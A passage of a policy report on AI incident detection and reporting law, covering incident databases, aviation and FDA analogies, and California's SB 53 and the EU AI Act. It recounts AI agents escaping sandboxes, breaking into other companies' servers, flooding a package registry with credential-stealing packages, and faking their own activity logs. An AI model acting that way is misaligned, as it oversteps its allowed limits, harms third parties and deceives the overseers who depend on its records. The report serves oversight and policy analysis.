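If the models had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI's files would contain a crashed server, some cancelled credentials and a note to JFrog about a software flaw. No victim would have announced the incident, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway, but by its own account it had told only JFrog about any of it by July 16.

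When the public hears about an event long after it happened, the company may not have noticed it, or may have noticed and said nothing. It helps to measure how long the company took to notice the event separately from how long it then took to disclose it.

| Event | From the event to staff noticing | From staff noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach the internet in May | Almost none | About ten weeks |
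| OpenAI's agents post on the German wiki | About four weeks, if the researchers are right | About ten weeks, by outsiders |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Nine days | One day |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Up to three months | Six days |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | About seven months | Under six weeks |
| AISI's tests | Up to three days | Seven days |

Anthropic's delays came mostly before anyone noticed the incidents. This suggests that the company failed to look, unless it avoided looking on purpose, and nothing published suggests that it did. OpenAI's two long delays came after somebody had noticed, so they are more likely to involve concealment. But "staff" could mean an engineer who closes a ticket or an executive who decides what to publish, and only the executive can conceal an event on the company's behalf.

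To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know who first understood what had happened, what they wrote down, and whether anyone with the authority to publish then decided against it. For the wiki, that means identifying the people behind the 33 addresses and reading the messages they sent after June 26. If a ticket was changed from "agents evading network limits" to "unusual traffic" after a lawyer joined the conversation, that would be strong evidence of concealment, whereas a ticket worded "unusual traffic" from the start would suggest that nobody had understood.

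Outside reviewers have had more access at some companies than at others. METR (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI limited the review to events between June 26 and July 13 and excluded its own investigation process. METR therefore could not establish what the team that saw the models online in late May did next. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, so METR can ask them when they first knew about the incidents.

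## How incident databases gather, classify and miss events

An incident database can include only what its sources know about and choose to report. For example, OpenAI's agents had been posting on the German wiki for weeks before outsiders found out, and no public database could list the episode until then.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between an event and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise that AI caused it. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 70% of the events reaching each stage passed it (an invented figure), only about 12% would enter the database.

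Near-misses are lost more often than accidents at most stages because there is no victim to complain. Some never get past the first stage. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers who let anyone download their models have trouble observing what goes wrong afterwards.

### Catalogues built from the news

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles they have come across, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 5,866 submissions had produced 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent most of the submissions. The OECD runs a larger catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about one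 event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so some of those incidents are probably duplicates.

The two catalogues also define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm", while the OECD requires actual harm and classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. When the UK AI Security Institute's test agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, the institute found no real harm. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 1633*, but it looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition.

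*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) criticized such databases for not tracking near-misses. The AI Incident Database's definition now includes them, but newspapers rarely cover them. Of 100 entries that the database shows sorted by outcome, 41 caused harm, 15 were near-misses and 44 were unclear. Near-misses should greatly outnumber accidents, so most of them are probably missing. Incident 1633 is in the database because the institute published a report and Reuters and the *Washington Post* covered it. If the institute had quietly tightened its network settings instead, volunteers would have had nothing to submit, as happens when a company settles a near-miss internally.

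Companies' own filings add little to incident databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the event, but it reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases (1.7%). This is weak evidence of concealment, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But it does show how much the databases depend on outsiders, who don't see near-misses inside a company's own systems.

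For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X, rather than news reports, for transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. Among more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents of deception, ignored instructions and similar conduct, few of which would have made the news. But users can post only what they see, so this method also misses whatever happens in a developer's own tests.

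### METR's list of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR saw 18 of them in its own tests of companies' models and found 24 in public documents. Companies taking part in its early-2026 risk assessment shared the other two anonymously.

A near-miss settled inside a company can therefore appear on this list, but only if the company allows it. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. A ranking of companies based on this list would mostly reflect how much they publish. METR writes that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

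The list is also selective, because METR included only the most interesting of the more than 100 solutions from its own tests that it judged to be cheating. None of the 44 agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, but an agent that did so would be unlikely to end up on the list.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their airline, but it had no way to share the warning with others. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021).

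The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The objection is understandable, since the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it and gives reporters limited immunity.

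According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days may still receive a finding of violation, but no fine or suspension. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified, and if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes (NASA, 2016).

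Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes all other identifying details and destroys the original. After more than 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity. By the end of 2023 it had received over two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, though it can't order anyone to fix a problem.

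A near-miss that an airline settles internally can still reach the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because any pilot, mechanic or controller involved can report it. The airline's insurance therefore hardly affects whether the near-miss is reported. A similar system would be harder to set up for AI. Engineers at AI companies have no licence to protect, so immunity from a regulator would be worth little to them. There are also so few leading developers that a description of an agent escaping a test might identify the company even without names.

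ASRS counts can't show how dangerous flying is. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023 without a matching rise in danger. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Immunity probably also skews the mix of reports, since a pilot who broke a rule has more reason to report it than one who only saw something worrying. NASA analyses only some of the reports in full for its public database, so the proportions there may mislead too.

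### Medical devices under milder labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of medical-device failures called MAUDE. Whoever files a report, often the manufacturer, classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA routinely reviews every report classified as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) checked whether reports of deaths were classified as deaths. Software searched reports from 1991 to 2020 and picked out 290,141 whose wording suggested a death or serious injury. Filers had classified 151,145 of them as deaths. After reading a sample of the rest, the researchers estimated that 23%, or about 31,552, also described a patient's death. By that estimate, about 17% of the deaths were classified as something else.

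The study doesn't show why. FDA rules require the "death" label even when nobody knows the cause, but a filer who was sure the device had played no part could honestly choose another label. Some reports are also wrongly labeled as deaths. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a review of reports about AI-based devices, found only two filed as deaths, and both stated that the device was not to blame.

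For two decades the FDA also let manufacturers keep many reports out of MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, they could send a spreadsheet of known problems every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing each event publicly. The programme was meant to save work, since about 15 staff faced thousands of similar reports a month. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal files since 2016. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal files received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon whose stapler had jammed during an operation searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none.

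The manufacturers had reported these events to the regulator, but the arrangement could still help them sell devices, because a sales representative could show doctors a competitor's public reports while the company's own were not public. A separate exemption let makers of pelvic mesh file one public "injury" report with a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 patients' cases attached.

The FDA ended the summary programme in June 2019 and released the old reports, which number more than six million according to ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* and 5.7 million according to KFF Health News. The release roughly doubled the public record. Even before then, losing an exemption could make a product suddenly look worse. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption.

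### Why counts need a denominator

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it goes wrong and what share of failures anyone reports. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes all three. In this invented example, an AI agent becomes twice as safe while its reported near-misses quadruple:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed | 1 million | 4 million |
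| Near-misses per million tasks | 50 | 25 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 100 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 5 | 20 |

The denominator of an incident rate is the number of tasks. California now collects driverless test cars' mileage every month, but most databases have nothing similar. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* points out that MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures doctors perform with a device. METR's 44 cases also come without a total number of agent runs.

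Dividing reports by the number of tasks still doesn't show what share of near-misses companies report. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to study trends, because a steady reporting bias cancels out. If companies had reported 10% of near-misses in both years, reports would have risen from 5 to 10, and dividing by tasks would correctly show the rate halving. But the share is unlikely to stay steady when a developer drops its insurance, prepares to sell stock or comes under a new law, which is when a researcher would most want to compare the figures.

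The count also depends on how many cases each entry covers. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some described patterns across many users.

### Estimating events from two overlapping lists

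Comparing two incomplete lists of near-misses can sometimes show how many events are missing from both. Suppose list A has 40 near-misses, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List A then includes 12 of the 30 events on list B, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all events, the total is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap, or 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different events, so 42 are on neither.

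| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not on list A | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies related methods to AI agents' logs. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly uses overlapping reporting systems to estimate deadly incidents at sea that none of them recorded. The estimate here is rough because the lists are so short. A standard correction for small numbers gives 97 events, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

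The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same set of events, under the same definition and over the same period.
- Researchers can tell when two entries describe the same event. If they overlooked three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.
- Appearing on one list doesn't make an event more or less likely to appear on the other.
- Every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

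The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor fail the third test because both rely on the news, and probably on many of the same articles. If shared sources raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 50 even though the events were the same. The estimate can also be too high. If companies used a confidential list mainly to report events that journalists had missed, the overlap might be only 6 and the estimate 200.

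Secrecy breaks the fourth assumption, and the lists give no sign of it. Suppose that, besides the 100 events, developers have another 300 near-misses recorded only in their own logs, with no chance of reaching either list. A still has 40 entries and B has 30, with 12 on both, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 400. Theodoro notes that unequal chances of being listed make the classical estimates too low, and that any estimate needs an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

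The method therefore estimates how many events outsiders could have found but didn't. Estimating the events they couldn't have found requires at least one list with a source inside the companies. In the Washington State study of workplace injuries, that source was workers who filed compensation claims.

### When a change of label leaves a trace

Birch, the hypothetical developer without insurance, closed its hospital near-miss as "permission settings corrected". How the database works determines whether an outsider could discover what that label left out.

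In MAUDE, the filer chooses an event's category and may have a stake in the choice. For part of the AI Incident Database, two annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classify each event independently and others review their work, according to the database. The filer no longer chooses the category, but the annotators still depend on somebody's description. If Birch sent them its ticket, they would probably see a routine repair. California's new braking rule avoids both problems because sensor readings determine what counts.

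A database should also keep earlier versions of an entry. The maker of the HeartMate 3 heart pump found no problem with the device or its use in nearly 90% of more than 4,500 reports in which the pump may have contributed to a patient's death, according to KFF Health News. When the maker concludes that the pump was not to blame, it files a corrective report. Many of these conclusions may be right, since the patients were already very ill, but readers can judge them only by comparing the first report with the correction. The AI Incident Database lets readers view an entry's history. Readers could see that Anthropic had changed from a milder to a harsher account of its break-ins because it had published both.

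Storing the raw facts probably matters most. Researchers could find the misfiled deaths because MAUDE kept each filer's written account beside the category, in some cases for decades. ASRS destroys the original reports to protect the people who write in, which removes most of the chance to find such errors later. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that voluntary AI databases usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators on request.

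If Birch kept the agent's log, an investigator could see which folder it opened, what was inside and how long it had access, whatever was written in the ticket. The patients' lawyers would also want the log, so Birch has a reason to delete it as soon as it can.

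## What current reporting laws require of AI developers

The law partly determines whether Birch can delete that log and tell nobody. According to premise 4, no law or contract makes up for the lack of an insurer. That is no longer obviously true, because California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

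Suppose Birch has grown large enough for all of these laws to apply to it, and one of its unreleased models finds a way onto the internet during a hacking test. The model breaks into a payroll company's server and reads some software settings, but no personal records. The payroll company spends $40,000 on cleanup and never finds out who did it, though Birch's engineers know.

### California's four kinds of incident

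California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or bodily injury.
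- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

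Every category except deception requires actual harm, and Birch's event did not cause enough to qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the payroll company's $40,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold.

A developer must report a qualifying incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

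The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic didn't notice its fourth break-in for about seven months. Even if that break-in had qualified, the deadline would have started only when the company noticed it.

SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, officials must also publish a yearly summary without names. California is therefore in a similar position to Alder's insurer, which heard about a near-miss and kept it private. But the insurer could ask its other clients whether their agents had the same fault, whereas SB 53 doesn't authorise the state to pass a report to other developers.

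The act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for not reporting, and only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face it. A developer with a high valuation but little revenue must also report, though the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Birch's break-in might appear in the summary. But the law covers only the assessments Birch chooses to make, so Birch can keep the summary short by assessing less.

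### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site doesn't quote any reasons from Snow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already compared the event with the law's definition.

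Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and the incident had to meet all three of its conditions. First, the models had to have deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide this. Second, the behaviour had to occur outside a test designed to bring it out. Arguably it did, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could exploit software flaws and had not planned for them to attack another company. The third condition was a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial loss and no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths.

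The evaluation exclusion in California's AI law applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to produce the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it too broadly, reporting that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The argument that OpenAI had to report became stronger after the hearing. In late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke, outside investigators reported that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deceiving the developer. Snow's statement was also an official's view, not a court ruling, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

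Birch would face the same question without a hearing. The deception category probably doesn't apply if its model left the logs alone. If the model faked them, Birch itself has to decide whether the model has become materially more dangerous. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a "no" was wrong, and SB 53 doesn't punish false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

An engineer at Birch who disagreed might not be legally protected for saying so. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, or about a violation of the act. A $40,000 break-in that Birch had no duty to report may be neither, though California's older whistleblower law might still protect the engineer.

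### Attempts to widen California's law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had fought SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near-misses. Under that wording, Birch would have to report its break-in if the payroll company's settings were confidential.

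The German wiki posts would probably not qualify, because the agents misused an open site without breaking into it. Anthropic's visa applications probably wouldn't either. OpenAI made its request two weeks before outside researchers revealed the wiki posts. If the researchers are right that OpenAI already knew about the posts, it proposed a definition that excluded an event it hadn't disclosed. That may be a coincidence, since a company that had just caused a break-in would naturally propose a rule about break-ins.

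California's definition has not changed since. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which the governor's office announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

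### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

New York had started with a wider rule. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* quoted wording that made certain events reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm, so Birch's break-in might well have qualified. New York ended up with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition, and the deadline doesn't affect Birch if the definition excludes its break-in.

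### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that leads to:

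- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a literal reader would conclude that Birch has nothing to report.

The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, and so does the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds a court. The code gives signatories five days to first report such a breach. One of the examples is a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage, which suggests a model can be the attacker as well as the target.

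A second difficulty for regulators is that the act applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the act, including the part played by an unreleased model. Birch's break-in, however, involved only an unreleased model. Some lawyers think a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but Birch could reply that it never planned to sell that model.

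OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June incident at an Australian government health portal.

OpenAI told the regulator about the event that Hugging Face had made public, but not about one that came to light later. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and a company could honestly read the rules as covering one event and not the other. But when the duty to report is uncertain, a company can most easily leave out the events that outsiders are least likely to discover, and premise 3 is strongest for those events.

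The European Commission doesn't treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

A separate EU reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on that duty doesn't address general-purpose models. Most other countries require less of developers. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

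### Federal rules in the United States

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws cover some events.

A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The cost of a $40,000 break-in isn't material, but news that a model had escaped might be. The rule doesn't apply if Birch's shares aren't publicly traded.

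All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. If Birch's model had opened the payroll records, the payroll company would probably have had to tell the affected employees. It would have described a break-in by an unknown attacker, because it didn't know about Birch.

The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, for example by concealing a known weakness. That gives Birch a reason not to advertise its test environment as escape-proof, but it doesn't require Birch to report anything.

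After Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications in October, a White House task force called for AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. NIST, the federal standards agency, and partner agencies issued guidance the same month. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to follow either. However, California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state law's own. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead, and would break California law if it failed to meet the document's standards.

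| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it, and who else can see it | Maximum penalty | Must Birch report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; a catastrophe; or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; other officials, but not the public | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Probably not |
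| EU AI Act | A serious incident, which the Commission says includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; five days for a breach under the code | AI Office; it can share some information with other governments in confidence | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unclear |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The public | Depends on the case | Probably not |
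| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Varies | No |

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bill defines such an incident by four independent triggers, three of which can be met without any harm. That would cover many more near-misses than SB 53 does. The bill's sponsor has since revised it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the new version with two rival bills.

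The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Birch's model broke into a server before any release, so approval would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who works beside the engineers might hear about a break-in without Birch having to report it, so this measure could matter more to Birch than a reporting deadline. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is law.

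### No regime asks who paid

None of the AI-specific laws requires a developer to report who paid for an incident. The four items California requires do not include it. Signatories to the EU code are expected to report the harm, the victims, the causes and any related near-misses, but not compensation. Securities rules come closest, because a listed company must describe an incident's likely effect on its finances. Insured and uninsured developers therefore have the same reporting duties, as insured and self-insured employers do in Missouri.

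AI developers don't have to report private settlements either. If the payroll company traced the break-in to Birch, and Birch paid it $200,000 in a confidential settlement, Birch wouldn't have to report the payment to anyone. American carmakers, by contrast, have to report even the repairs they make as goodwill.

The settlement could also keep the payroll company from reporting the incident to the state. Members of the public can report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but confidentiality clauses usually allow only disclosures that the law requires, and the law doesn't require this one. SB 53 stops a developer from using contracts to silence its own safety staff, but it doesn't give customers or victims the same protection.

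### The case for narrow thresholds

California's legislators meant SB 53 to be narrow. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach", and the law's own findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a wider bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told KQED that he had worked hard to produce one the governor would sign. Another wide bill would have produced no reports if Newsom had vetoed it too. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to catch every cyber incident at an AI developer.

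The strongest practical argument against a broad reporting duty is the number of reports it would produce. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in August. If one in 10,000 contained some minor unauthorised action (an invented rate), Anthropic alone would have to file about 48,000 reports with the state. The FDA had a similar problem with medical device reports, and its solution kept millions of them out of the public database. A broad duty might also make companies look less closely for problems, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, adds that AI changes so fast that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work.

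Arnold and Llerena reply that with a threshold of 50 deaths, the government would receive reports only of incidents it already knew about. They also think the deception category is circular, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows a higher risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is meant to prompt that investigation. LawAI adds that no public data shows whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in used more than 10^26 calculations. If it used fewer, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report that model's conduct, however dangerous it was.

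The argument that a reporting duty would produce too many reports is good for minor misbehaviour inside a company's own systems, but much weaker for break-ins at other companies. Anthropic has disclosed only four such break-ins, so a duty to report every one, whatever the damage, would have required it to file four short forms.

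## Reporting duties that would offset the incentive to stay silent

If a law required Birch, the hypothetical developer without insurance, to report its payroll break-in on a short form, Birch would still compare the cost of reporting with the cost of staying silent. In the hospital example, telling an outsider gained Birch nothing and cost it $0.3 million on average, because the story might leak. A reporting duty offsets the incentive to stay silent only if silence costs Birch more than that.

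### When silence stops paying

Suppose reporting a near-miss costs a company C, the fine for not reporting it is F, and the chance that the regulator finds out is q. Silence then costs q × F on average, so reporting is cheaper when q is greater than C ÷ F. Reporting would cost Birch $300,000, so with a $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 30%. With a $10 million fine, the chance only has to be above 3%.

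| Fine for each unreported near-miss | Chance of discovery above which Birch should report |
|---|---|
| $20,000 (about what Honda paid for each unreported death or injury) | None, because silence is cheaper even if discovery is certain |
| $1 million (the maximum under California's SB 53) | 30% |
| $10 million | 3% |
| $300 million (the EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue) | 0.1% |

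An insured developer may need a stronger incentive to report. In the earlier example of a near-miss with a 0.5% chance of a claim, reporting cost the insured developer $0.45 million. The expected fine exceeds that cost only if the chance of discovery is above 45% with the $1 million fine, or above 4.5% with the $10 million fine.

These figures are rough. Getting caught usually costs a company more than the fine. Cruise, for example, lost its permits. If Birch would also lose $2 million of business, a $1 million fine would be enough to offset the incentive to stay silent once the chance of discovery passed 10%. On the other hand, companies probably pay more attention to the fines regulators have imposed than to the legal maximum, and the engineer who closes the ticket doesn't pay the fine.

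### A lower penalty for those who come forward

A regulator can also charge companies less if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled an authority that investigates a random fraction of people and fines those who have done something harmful, but lets offenders confess and pay a smaller sum. If the authority investigates 10% of people and the fine is $10 million, an offender who stays silent pays $1 million on average, so a guaranteed payment of $1 million or slightly less is enough to make them confess. Offenders pay about as much on average as before, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess.

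Birch would also bear the $0.3 million cost of a possible leak, so its bill after confessing could be at most $0.7 million. A much smaller bill would give Birch less reason to prevent the next offence. If it paid only $0.1 million, an offence would cost it $0.4 million in all instead of $1 million. The discount also works only if the authority keeps investigating, because with no chance of discovery, even a tiny bill for confessing would keep everyone silent.

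This is easier for near-misses, because the law often imposes no fine for an event that hurt nobody. A legislature could impose no fine for a near-miss and a large one for hiding it. American law already penalizes failure to report separately in other fields. As Kaplow and Shavell note, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can face fines, or its managers can face prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

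### A trigger made of plain facts

Birch faces no fine if it can honestly decide that its near-miss wasn't reportable. Premise 4, that nothing fills the gap left by not having an insurer, will stay partly true as long as the law requires reports only after someone is hurt.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, is a better starting point. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident.

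Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that Anthropic's visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, although nobody hacked anything. Birch's break-in at the payroll company probably qualifies too, but Birch could argue that the break-in wasn't "significant", or that it had told the model to look for security flaws. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as through instructions hidden on a web page, so an engineer would have to work out the cause before knowing whether to report.

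A mandatory rule could avoid most of these arguments by listing events that a computer can record:

- An agent connects to a network address that its operator had not approved for the task.
- An agent uses a password or key that its operator had not given it.
- An agent changes data on a system outside the task's approved list.
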